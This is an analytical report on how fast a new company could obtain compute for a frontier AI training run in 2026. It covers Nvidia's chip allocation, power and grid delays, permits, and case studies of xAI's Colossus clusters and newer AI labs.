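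Huang has an interest in seeming fair. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, calls him an unreliable narrator who is promoting his own company. According to Fortune (2024), Nvidia risks customers ordering more than they need or switching to AMD if they suspect favouritism. That risk also gives Nvidia a reason to be fair, especially to large customers who share information with each other.

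Other reports suggest that Nvidia uses some discretion in allocating chips, rather than simply filling orders in sequence. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Huang has always watched closely how the company divides its chips among cloud providers. Tom's Hardware describes a report that Amazon and Google tell Huang about their own new AI chips before announcing them, to avoid surprising a supplier they depend on. They would have less reason to do this if order dates alone determined who gets chips.

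Nvidia's control also extends to its customers' customers. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late November 2026, neoclouds had to tell Nvidia who would use the GPUs and how much capacity each user needed before it would allocate any. The article adds that Nvidia could take chips back if a data center fell behind schedule. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* covered a claim that cloud providers could lease certain GPUs only to customers Nvidia had approved. A newcomer that pays a neocloud for its place in the queue may therefore still need Nvidia's consent.

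This discretion could help a newcomer. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) puts Nvidia's data center revenue at $107.6 billion for the quarter reported in November 2026, with $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from neoclouds and AI developers. The hyperscalers are designing chips to replace Nvidia's, so Nvidia has a reason to cultivate other customers. If each B200 costs $50,000 including its share of the server, 13,000 of them would cost $650 million, or 0.6% of that quarter's data center revenue. Nvidia could fill such an order with chips it takes back from a delayed site, if the newcomer had somewhere to put them.

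Money alone does not guarantee this treatment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* covers a report that Nvidia had enough supply to deliver only about $700 million of the order. The order was for a less powerful chip that meets export rules, and Nvidia may care less about making it. Still, a customer offering $70 billion apparently could not persuade Nvidia to change its plans.

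### AMD chips, TPUs and second-hand GPUs

Buying another company's chips avoids Nvidia's queue but not the shortage that causes it. AMD and Google are among the four designers that use nearly all the HBM, and their chips go through the same packaging process as Nvidia's. AMD's newest chip, the MI450, has also been slow to reach full production, and TrendForce reports that AMD lowered its estimates as a result. A buyer whose software was written for Nvidia GPUs would then need time to adapt it.

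Google's TPUs are good enough for frontier training. Patel notes in *Jensen Huang*, the transcript of the April interview, that developers trained both Claude and Gemini on them. But Anthropic's large TPU agreement of April 2026 was for capacity starting in 2027, and a newcomer is unlikely to get TPUs sooner than Anthropic. Huang also argues that a buyer of specialised chips such as TPUs usually has to run them itself, whereas any data center company can run Nvidia's systems. He is describing a competitor's product, but the point matters to a newcomer without experienced staff, which would find it easier to rent TPUs from Google's cloud, if Google had any free.

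Custom chips may become a larger alternative later. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* forecasts that shipments of chips such as TPUs will pass 15 million in 2028, overtaking data center GPUs. Hyperscalers will install most of these in their own data centers, so this growth should help companies renting compute more than those buying chips.

In late 2026, the fastest way to own chips was to buy them second-hand. Thousands of B300s intended for data centers with Chinese tenants came up for resale after the US government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, according to Faisal's article on customer lists. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that some sellers also refused to supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese firms, which may leave more chips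 for other buyers.

A newcomer could face a wait of 26 to 40 weeks for B300s from the factory in the same month that other companies were trying to sell theirs. To train a model on the resold chips, the newcomer would also need matching network equipment and would probably have to combine chips from several sellers. The supply of resold chips came from a single rule change and may not last.

### How long it takes to expand production

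A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, equip and bring to full output. Adding lines to an existing site can be quicker. Huang told Patel that no bottleneck in the chip supply chain lasts more than two or three years, because manufacturers will expand once they are convinced the demand exists.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its advanced packaging process, rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly a fivefold increase. But packaging is probably easier to expand than logic or memory, which both depend on factories that take longer to build.

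The supply of logic chips may be the next bottleneck. Epoch AI's estimate of 12% covers several generations of TSMC's technology, but new AI chips are moving to its 3-nanometre process. Patel cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI will use 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. At 60%, AI chip designers could increase their supply by two thirds if they outbid every other customer. At 86%, they could add only 16%, because few wafers would be left to take from phone makers.

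Nvidia is paying to relieve some of these limits. In October 2026 it announced deals worth billions of dollars with six suppliers of packaging, testing and other parts. The deals will bring extra supply from 2027 through 2028 and reserve capacity for Nvidia (Uko, 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*). By April it already had almost $100 billion in purchase commitments to suppliers, and SemiAnalysis expected the total to reach $250 billion. A newcomer that designed its own chip and offered to fund a new production line would therefore compete with Nvidia for suppliers and still wait years for the first chips.

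## How long it takes to get buildings and power

Chips can arrive before the buyer has a building with power for them. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, February 2026) reported that a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. It can take more than four years from the purchase of the land, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026). A newcomer with a six-month deadline has to find a building that already has power, or pay for unusual ways of getting one.

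### How Epoch AI tracks construction

Data center owners publish little about construction progress, so the best public data come from outside observers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group tracks data centers with an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute. Satellite images show when builders clear the land, finish the roofs and install cooling. Permits list the generators and gas turbines, and companies sometimes disclose how many chips they have installed.

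Cooling equipment is the main clue to a site's power, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor area and its fans, and then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak overhead

IT power is the most that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The peak overhead adds the electricity that cooling and other equipment need, and is usually 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other owners. For a Google building in Omaha, the model's estimate of the capacity of seven cooling towers was 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. The model is less accurate elsewhere, and Epoch AI thinks 80% of its estimates of IT power are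 within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Images rarely show when the computers inside start working. Epoch AI therefore assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, the typical time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. It sets a later date if cooling or power is still missing by then. On this assumption, a newcomer that bought a building the day its roof was finished would have one month of its six left when the computers started working.

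### From cleared land to one gigawatt

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, November 2025) reported that the largest American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of total facility power. None of the sites had reached that level yet, so the range depended on forecasts. The low end was xAI's projection of 12 months for Colossus 2, its second data center in Memphis, which now belongs to SpaceX.

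The table compares the forecasts with Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The ranking gives current figures for the three largest sites, so the other two must have had less power than Abilene.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | IT power, November 2026 | Total facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.2 GW |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | February 2026 | 946 MW | 1.3 GW |
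| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026 | under 824 MW | under 1 GW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | under 824 MW | under 1 GW |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.2 GW |

The last column is IT power multiplied by Epoch AI's usual overheads. Three of the five sites had probably passed one gigawatt by November 2026. The other two, Microsoft's and Meta's, may have been close, given the margin of error, but they were eight and six months late, respectively.

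Colossus 2 was built very quickly, even though it was late. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to 28 February 2025. The site had 239 MW of IT power by 19 October, 490 MW by 6 April 2026 and 946 MW by 15 June, so its total power passed one gigawatt 13 to 15.5 months after work began. Musk had announced the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" in January 2026, in a post that 3DTested reproduces, but Epoch AI's estimate for that month was 239 MW.

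The later phases of a site are harder to forecast than the first. The first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was running by mid-April 2026, close to the forecast of March, but Epoch AI has moved its forecast for the site's completion from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

A newcomer training a model with 10^26 operations needs about 40 MW. The closest comparison is a site in New Jersey that the developer DataOne built for Nebius. In March 2025, DataOne aimed to deliver the first 50 MW in four months, using prefabricated parts. Some suppliers delivered late, and installing the electrical and cooling equipment took far longer than putting up the building. About 25 MW was ready in October and the full 50 MW in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months. Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider this very fast for the industry. Only the first Colossus building,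 in a converted factory, was clearly ready within six months.

### What a data center costs

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated costs at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion was for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including land, construction and electrical equipment. Its current figure is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, but most of the difference comes from the change of unit rather than a fall in costs. Epoch AI sets IT power at 1.14 times server power, so the 2025 estimate is equivalent to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

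The cost is typically about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. This is the right figure for estimating the cost of the clusters in the first section, because their megawatts also include cooling.

| Operations in the run | Total facility power | Total cost | Part for land, building and utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 40 MW | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 3 × 10^26 | 120 MW | $3.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
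| 10^27 | 400 MW | $12 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | 600 MW | $18 billion | $5.7 billion |

The top row is probably too low for a newcomer. Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every owner and type of chip, but servers for 29,000 H100s would have cost at least $1.45 billion at 2023 prices. The split between hardware and other costs is more useful. Paying double for the land, building and utilities to get them sooner would raise a newcomer's total bill by only about a third.

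### Grid connections and transformers

Before a large data center can connect to the grid, the utility has to study whether its lines and substations can carry the load and then build whatever is missing. The wait is more than five years in some regions of the United States, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas.

Speculative requests make the queues longer. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues believe that 311 GW of this will never be built. Texas now requires applicants to prove that they control their site and to pay a study fee of at least $100,000, which has slowed speculative filings.

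Clearing out a queue can also delay serious projects. In August 2026, the governor of Texas ordered every data center seeking a grid connection to undergo an audit before proceeding. According to Data Center World, the research firm BloombergNEF estimated that this could delay 49.8 GW of projects, about a fifth of the American pipeline.

A finished data center may be no use to a newcomer if it lacks power. Digital Realty and Stack Infrastructure each built a 48 MW data center in Santa Clara, California, slightly more capacity than a run of 10^26 operations needs. Both stood empty in November 2025, pending a $450 million upgrade by the city's utility that is due in 2028, according to Energy Central's *Data centers in Nvidia’s hometown stand empty awaiting power*. Stack had applied for planning approval in 2021. It offered 12 MW for immediate lease in a brochure quoted by Fortune (2025).

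Even a site with an approved grid connection needs transformers, which convert the grid's high voltage to a voltage the data center can use. Large transformers depend on specialised parts that few companies make. In June 2026, Reinhausen quoted three to five years for a bushing, an insulated fitting that the manufacturer needs before it can deliver the transformer. Most other important electrical equipment took over a year, and Hitachi Energy, Mitsubishi Electric and GE Vernova had sold their main product lines three to four years ahead.

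Money can shorten the wait for this equipment, at least somewhat. Manufacturers give places in the queue to customers who pay in advance, and some American companies now act as brokers for Chinese suppliers with shorter waits. But established developers order the equipment long before they start building, so a newcomer who pays the same deposit still joins the queue behind them.

### Gas turbines, air permits and local opposition

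A newcomer who gives up on the grid and orders a gas power plant must wait for turbines. An executive at the turbine maker Mitsubishi Power said delivery times across the industry were five years (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). Siemens Energy had no free production slots until its 2028 financial year, S&P Global reported in June 2026. GE Vernova had orders and reservations for 116 GW by mid-2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). It hopes to make 24 GW a year by 2028, Industrial Info Resources reports, and even at that rate the 116 GW would take almost five years.

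Burning gas also requires an air permit, which can delay a project. The permit applications for Oracle's planned data center in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, part of the Stargate programme for OpenAI, covered two separate gas plants. Each had a proposed limit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other 388. They received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed their decision by three months.

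In April 2026, Oracle switched to fuel cells, which emit much less, but these also run on gas and the site had no pipeline. Oracle could clearly afford the equipment, but it lacked permission to bring in the fuel. The state refused to let a pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027 when Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast for first power to 2029.

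Local opposition contributed to that delay, and it can stop projects before they begin. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills to suspend new data center permits, and four Indiana counties had enacted bans. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the bans mostly covered places where nobody was building. Maine had less than 5 MW of data center capacity planned when its governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban.

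### How common delays are

Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate expects 30 to 50% of the projects due in 2026 to be late, after 26% of 110 projects were late in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that the analytics company SynMax used satellite images to estimate that about 40% of American sites due in 2026 are at risk of delay, which the companies building them denied.

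Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline counted many projects that were never realistic and often lacked financing or equipment. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of the capacity hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America in 2026 by only about 1%, and its forecast of the capacity they would lease from developers by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, and a stable forecast can still be wrong, but the company's reasons for leaving out the early projects are sound.

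The more pessimistic numbers may be more realistic for a newcomer. Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute many delays to inexperienced developers, who underestimate how long suppliers and inspections take. Experienced developers have spare sites in several states, a local lawyer for each and equipment on order. A newcomer can hire one of these developers, but other customers have usually reserved their capacity.

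### Ways to pay for speed

The quickest way to get power without the grid is to rent gas turbines that come on trailers. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, Colossus 2 had no grid power in May 2026. Its power came from about 59 mobile turbines, with a combined capacity of 1.3 GW, at a former power plant just across the state line in Mississippi.

State regulators there let trailer-mounted turbines run for up to a year without a permit. In April 2026, the civil rights organisation NAACP and environmental groups sued xAI, arguing that federal law allows no such exemption, and in May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down. xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. A newcomer that copied this method could lose the use of its whole cluster during a training run.

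Mobile turbines are also limited in number. SpaceX agreed in April 2026 to buy about $2 billion worth, and xAI accounts for 67% of the order book of Solaris, which rents it most of its turbines. Latitude Media reported from Sightline's data that only 3% of the data centers due in 2026 planned to rely entirely on their own power, though SemiAnalysis sees large developers moving in that direction.

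Batteries can make a weak or unsteady supply usable, though they do not generate electricity. During training, thousands of GPUs pause and resume at the same moment, so a cluster's demand jumps within milliseconds. Batteries absorb these jumps and cover short interruptions. Oracle is paying for batteries to support the load of a Michigan data center under an agreement with the utility DTE.

Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Oracle's would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, far less than the turbines they replaced, so an air permit is easier to get. Fuel cells suit a site that already has a large gas pipeline.

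Converting an existing building saves construction time. Colossus 2 occupies a warehouse from 2023, and its first 239 MW was running less than eight months after work on the site began, at an estimated cost of $9.1 billion. The time saved is limited because putting up a building is quick compared with the work inside it, as DataOne found in New Jersey. For a newcomer, an old factory or power plant is most useful if it still has a large grid connection. Some companies now sell or lease land with one already in place.

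### What a month's delay costs

Developers accept expensive electricity because idle chips cost them more. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this for 4,317 locations in the continental United States. It models the hourly power demand of a training cluster, including cooling for the local climate. For 100,000 H100s, the power system must supply up to 131 MW.

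They compared the grid with an on-site gas plant and with two designs that use solar panels and batteries. One solar design distributes alternating current (AC), as the grid does. The other uses direct current (DC) throughout, which avoids converting the panels' output to AC and back to DC for the chips. Every off-grid design had to meet the full load in 99% of hours.

Newkirk and colleagues assume 24 months to build solar with batteries, about four years for gas because of the wait for turbines, and two and a half to five years for a grid connection, depending on the state. They then add the value of the computing lost during construction to the cost of each option:

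Adjusted cost per kilowatt-hour = (construction + operation + lost computing) / electricity delivered

The cost of lost computing is the number of idle GPU-hours multiplied by a rent of $2.40 per GPU-hour. Future costs and future electricity are both discounted at 7% a year.

The grid is usually cheapest when only the cost of electricity is counted. When lost computing is included, DC solar is cheapest in 85% of locations. If gas takes three years instead of four, DC solar is still cheapest in about 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%. DC solar is also cheaper than AC solar by an average of 18%, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

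Using the study's inputs, a one-month delay for 100,000 GPUs loses $175 million of computing, at $2.40 per GPU-hour and 730 hours a month. Running at the full 131 MW, the GPUs would use 96 million kilowatt-hours a month. Off-grid DC solar in West Texas costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour and grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents, so using solar adds about $21 million a month. One month's delay therefore costs as much as eight and a half months of the extra cost of solar. For 29,000 H100s, each month of delay costs $51 million, and solar adds $6 million a month.

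The $175 million overstates the loss for a buyer who has not yet paid for the chips. Rent has to cover the cost of the hardware, and a buyer who knows that power will be late can order the hardware later. If half the rent covers costs the buyer can postpone, a month's delay still costs as much as a little over four months of the more expensive electricity, so getting power sooner is clearly the better choice.

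Other assumptions affect which power source comes out best. The grid waiting times are for power plants seeking to connect, because good data on large consumers don't exist. Some equipment for DC systems of this size isn't yet on the market. Newkirk and colleagues also leave out upgrades the utility might need to make, which favors the grid, and assume that land is easy to acquire, which favors solar.

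The fastest option modelled takes two years, so none would help a newcomer who has only six months. But the study suggests how much that buyer should be willing to pay for rented turbines or a building that already has power. At 131 MW, an extra $1 per kilowatt-hour would add $96 million a month, which is less than the computing is worth.

### Amazon's racks without power

In October 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon was receiving Nvidia racks faster than it could power them. It had seen internal emails from August about a new process called Early Rack Receipt, under which Amazon takes ownership of racks before they reach the data center. Amazon expected about $5 billion worth of GB300 racks that month and about $3 billion a month afterwards. Some sites had space for the racks but not enough electricity to switch them on, so Amazon put them in warehouses.

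Racks worth $3 billion need roughly 115 MW of IT power, based on Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt. Amazon would have to bring that much new power into use every month to keep up with these deliveries.

There is good evidence that Amazon regularly stores finished hardware near its sites. Business Insider had documents, and an Amazon spokesperson confirmed the practice, according to *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026). The spokesperson called it common and disputed that Amazon as a whole lacked a workable plan for installing the racks. *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”* (Wallstreetcn, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, adds that at least one supply-chain team had complained about the lack of a plan, and that Amazon had to build housing in West Texas for electricians and plumbers because too few lived there.

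The scale of the problem is much less certain. The emails give the value of the racks that Amazon expected to receive, but nobody has published how many were waiting for power or for how long. The length of the wait matters because two weeks in a warehouse is normal, but a rack left there for six months loses a good part of its value. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes much of the industry's hardware as gathering dust, which goes well beyond what the emails show. It and the other accounts all rely on Business Insider, so they add no independent confirmation.

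Amazon paid early because it feared the racks would otherwise go to someone else, so it is unlikely to sell them to a newcomer. But the episode suggests that a newcomer with 40 MW of working capacity could try to trade part of it for chips, since even Amazon is short of such capacity.

### Training one model at several sites

If no single site has enough power, a developer can train one model across several large clusters, provided it connects them with fast links and has them exchange results less often.

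Mehboob and Zink (2026), in *PowerScale*, give the time for one exchange between a site and the computer that combines the results as

T = 2d/c + D/B

where d is the distance, c the speed of the signal, D the size of the update and B the capacity of the link. Over 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre, the first term is about a hundredth of a second. The second is much larger for a big model. Even at 400 gigabits per second, the two-terabyte update of a trillion-parameter model takes 40 seconds.

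If each training step takes ten seconds, a 40-second pause after every step would make the run take five times as long. If each site instead trains alone for 100 steps before exchanging results, the pause adds only 4% to the training time. However, the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the combined model worse.

PowerScale groups nearby sites into regions. Sites within a region exchange updates often, and each region sends one combined update to a central point without waiting for other regions. These long-distance exchanges become rarer as training progresses and the updates get smaller. In the usual design, every site sends its update to the central point and waits for the slowest site. In a simulation of 100 sites, PowerScale used up to 3.9 times less energy than the usual design and reached the same accuracy in the same time or slightly less.

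That mainly saves energy, but a newcomer in a hurry has more need to save time. The result also comes from a simulation that assumes the training data is already at every site. What the largest companies already do is stronger evidence that the general approach works. Microsoft links data centers in different states through a dedicated network to train single models, and Google spreads its largest training runs over several campuses and cities. Both companies own the sites and have engineers who have spent years on the problem.

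For a run of 10^26 operations, a newcomer could look for four sites of about 10 MW each instead of one 40 MW site. Stack's 12 MW in Santa Clara would have powered at least 8,000 H100s. Each site would need thousands of chips on a fast internal network, and the newcomer would have to lease fibre between the sites and find staff who can keep the training stable. A run of 10^27 operations would take ten 40 MW sites, each big enough for a frontier-scale cluster.

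## Newcomers that built or booked their own clusters

Few buyers have gone from no compute to a frontier-scale cluster. The best documented is xAI, an AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that is now part of SpaceX. Around 1 September 2024, xAI opened Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 H100s. A run of 10^26 operations takes fewer than a third of those chips. Three AI labs founded since 2024 and a Saudi state company have since sought large clusters, with waits ranging from days to more than a year.

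### When xAI's 122 days began

*Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Musk's post of 2 September 2024 about the cluster: "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days." SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, repeats the 122-day figure and compares it with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW data center.

Musk did not say what counted as the start. Counting back 122 days from the opening gives about 1 May 2024, five weeks before the Memphis chamber of commerce announced the project on 5 June. xAI raised $6 billion in May, around the time the work started.

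The search for a site came earlier. Local officials had spent months in private talks with xAI before the announcement, according to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project.

xAI must also have arranged for at least some of the chips before May. A GPU takes about four months to make, so most of the chips that reached Memphis in July and August were probably in production by the end of April. Either xAI had already ordered them, or Nvidia gave it chips that it was making for someone else. Electrek reported in June 2024 on Nvidia emails, obtained by the broadcaster CNBC, which mention that Musk was trying to secure GPUs for the "world's largest cluster". The 122 days therefore leave out much of the time a newcomer would spend waiting for chips.

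xAI began training 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Nvidia, although most of the racks may have come later. It split the servers between Dell and Super Micro, and an analyst quoted by Fortune (2024) expected Dell to supply about half. At 2023 prices, servers for 100,000 H100s would have cost between $5 billion and $6.3 billion, roughly the amount xAI had just raised.

In June 2024 Musk confirmed that he had diverted Nvidia chips from Tesla to the social network X and to xAI, because Tesla had nowhere to switch them on (Bloomberg's *Musk gives explanation for why chips diverted from Tesla to X* (2024)). According to an Nvidia memo from December 2023, 12,000 H100s were going to X, and Tesla was to get X's later deliveries in exchange. It is unclear how many of these chips ended up in Colossus, but even all 12,000 would have been only 12% of the cluster.

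Musk's standing with Nvidia probably mattered more. He expected Tesla alone to spend $3 billion to $4 billion on Nvidia hardware in 2024. An ordinary newcomer lacks that record as a customer and has no second company to swap places with in the queue.

### Power for the first 100,000 GPUs

xAI saved construction time by moving into a former Electrolux appliance factory. The industrial park around it already had a substation, a large water main and a 16-inch gas main, according to MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025). MLGW is Memphis' publicly owned utility.

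The grid could not supply the whole cluster when it opened. The table shows the power available according to MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024) and the 2025 update. The last column assumes 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment.

| Date | Power from the grid | H100s it could run |
|---|---|---|
| When xAI arrived | 8 MW | 5,700 |
| 1 August 2024 | 50 MW | 36,000 |
| By mid-2025 | 150 MW | 107,000 |

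When Musk posted that 100,000 GPUs were online, the grid could run only about a third of them. Gas turbines supplied most of the remaining power. Fortune (2025) reported that the first facility was still not fully online in January 2025 and still relied on temporary generators. Musk probably used "online" to mean that xAI had installed and connected the GPUs, not that all of them could run at full load.

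Raising the nearby substation to 50 MW, the first increase in grid power, cost only $760,000, according to the local broadcaster WREG. Since 50 MW was enough for 29,000 H100s, a newcomer in the same building could have started a run of 10^26 operations three months after starting work, without any turbines. But it would have needed to find a similar building, and many more companies are looking for them now than in early 2024.

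Getting the next 100 MW took much longer, although xAI paid for a new substation and improvements to the transmission lines. It was to recover some of the cost through monthly credits worth about $24 million. xAI also needed approval from the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies Memphis, which it received in November 2024 (Louisville Public Media, 2024). Doug McGowen, who runs MLGW, told the city council that the limit on supply was "a physics problem, not a political problem". A customer who pays for the equipment still has to wait for the utility to study the grid.

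Tesla also supplied batteries, and by mid-2025 the site had 150 MW of its Megapacks for outages and hours of high demand (Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee*). xAI needs this backup because it agreed to use less grid power when the region is short of it. Tesla sells Megapacks to other companies too, but unlike most buyers, xAI has the same chief executive as Tesla.

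### Turbines without permits

The turbines let xAI open the site most of a year before it had enough grid power, but it ran them without air permits. According to SELC's timeline, xAI installed them shortly after the June 2024 announcement. On 1 August, SELC asked the county health department for any permits covering the site, and the department had none.

xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. In April, SELC published aerial photographs that showed 35. Memphis' mayor said that only 15 were running, and SELC returned with a thermal camera, which showed more than 30 in operation. SELC is a party to the dispute, but Wittenberg (2025), in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines*, also reports that xAI ran as many as 35, without pollution controls.

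The county held that temporary turbines did not need a permit. In June 2025, SELC gave notice on behalf of the NAACP that it intended to sue, and xAI removed the turbines that its application did not cover. The county approved the other 15 on 2 July. Opponents appealed, but in December the local air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot.

By the time xAI got its permit, the cluster had been open for ten months, long enough for three 100-day training runs. The dispute therefore never stopped xAI from using Colossus 1 as intended. People living nearby bore part of the burden. SELC cites a study based on NASA data that found 3% more nitrogen dioxide in the air after xAI arrived, though other sources of pollution may also have changed.

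Copying this approach would be riskier in late 2026. In January, the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that even portable or temporary turbines need permits. A federal judge has also refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over the Mississippi turbines that power Colossus 2 (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). A newcomer could still bet that its training run will finish before a court acts, but its lenders and landlord might not accept that risk.

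### The doubling, and how Colossus 1 compares with later clusters

In the same post, Musk promised to double Colossus to 200,000 GPUs within a few months. xAI says the doubling took about 92 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. If the 92 days began right after the first 122, xAI finished in early December 2024.

That many GPUs need about 280 MW, and the grid was still supplying at most 50 MW. The turbines could have made up some of the difference, but the site was not fully online a month later. The 92 days are therefore probably how long xAI took to install the GPUs, not how long it took to get them all running. Adding 100,000 GPUs in three months was still an impressive feat of purchasing, but by then xAI was a proven customer with a working site, no longer a newcomer.

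In September 2024, Colossus 1 had more GPUs than any other AI cluster. xAI had trained its previous model, Grok-2, on only about 15,000 H100s. Since then, the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Colossus 1 reportedly has more than 220,000 GPUs and Colossus 2 more than 550,000, according to Digital Citizen's *SpaceX Expands Its AI Compute Business With New Colossus 2 Deal*. All the chips at Colossus 2 are Blackwells, each at least twice as fast as an H100, so the site has at least 11 times the computing capacity Colossus 1 had when it opened.

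However, a newcomer does not need to match Colossus 2 to train a frontier model. At 40% utilisation, the original 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days and one of 3 × 10^26 in 87 days, so a copy of the 2024 cluster would still be big enough to train a very good model in 2026.

Growing in stages may have made Colossus 1 less useful to its owner. It now contains three kinds of chip because xAI added newer ones as they became available. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that the mixed chips, an ageing network and slow connections to sites more than ten miles away made it hard to use for xAI's Grok models. SpaceX later leased it to Anthropic. The problems seem to have arisen when SpaceX tried to combine Colossus 1 with its other sites, which a newcomer with a single cluster would not have to do.

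### Three AI labs founded since 2024

Reflection AI, a startup that develops openly available models, got its cluster faster than xAI did. In June 2026 it signed a contract with SpaceX for immediate access to GB300 chips in Colossus 2, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). It agreed to pay $150 million a month from 1 July 2026 through 2029, after an initial ramp-up in capacity, for a total of about $6.3 billion (OODA Loop's *SpaceX signs computing power deal with open-source AI startup Reflection*, citing materials that CNBC saw).

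Neither company has disclosed the number of chips, but the payment allows a rough estimate. $150 million a month pays for about 41,000 GPUs at the spring spot price of about $5 per GPU-hour, or about 17,000 at the $12 that some of SpaceX's large customers paid in the autumn. Either number is enough for a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, which takes about 13,000 B200s. So Reflection probably obtained frontier-scale compute within weeks of signing, during a shortage.

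Reflection had to make a long commitment to get this capacity. At these rates, 100 days of it would cost about $490 million, but Reflection promised to pay nearly 13 times as much. The negotiations may also have taken months. And the deal depended on SpaceX having chips it was willing to rent out, and few owners of large clusters had such chips at the time.

Thinking Machines Lab faces a much longer wait for a much larger amount of compute. Mira Murati founded the company after leaving OpenAI, where she was technology chief, in September 2024. Its first large funding round raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, and Nvidia was among the investors (The Decoder's *Nvidia and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab announce long-term AI partnership*). In March 2026 it agreed to install at least 1 GW of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia gave early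 2027 as the target for the first systems and invested a further undisclosed sum in the company.

Thinking Machines will therefore wait most of a year after signing, and even longer after its first funding. This is partly because it chose chips that were not yet on sale, which even the first customer has to wait for. A gigawatt is also about 25 times the power that a run of 10^26 operations needs on H100s, and only the largest labs had come near it by then, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026). A company can rent smaller clusters in the meantime, so this wait is a poor guide to how long it takes to get enough chips for one run.

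Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $30 billion, 15 times what Thinking Machines raised in its first round. Nvidia's investment, later funding rounds or a landlord that borrows against the contract will have to cover the rest.

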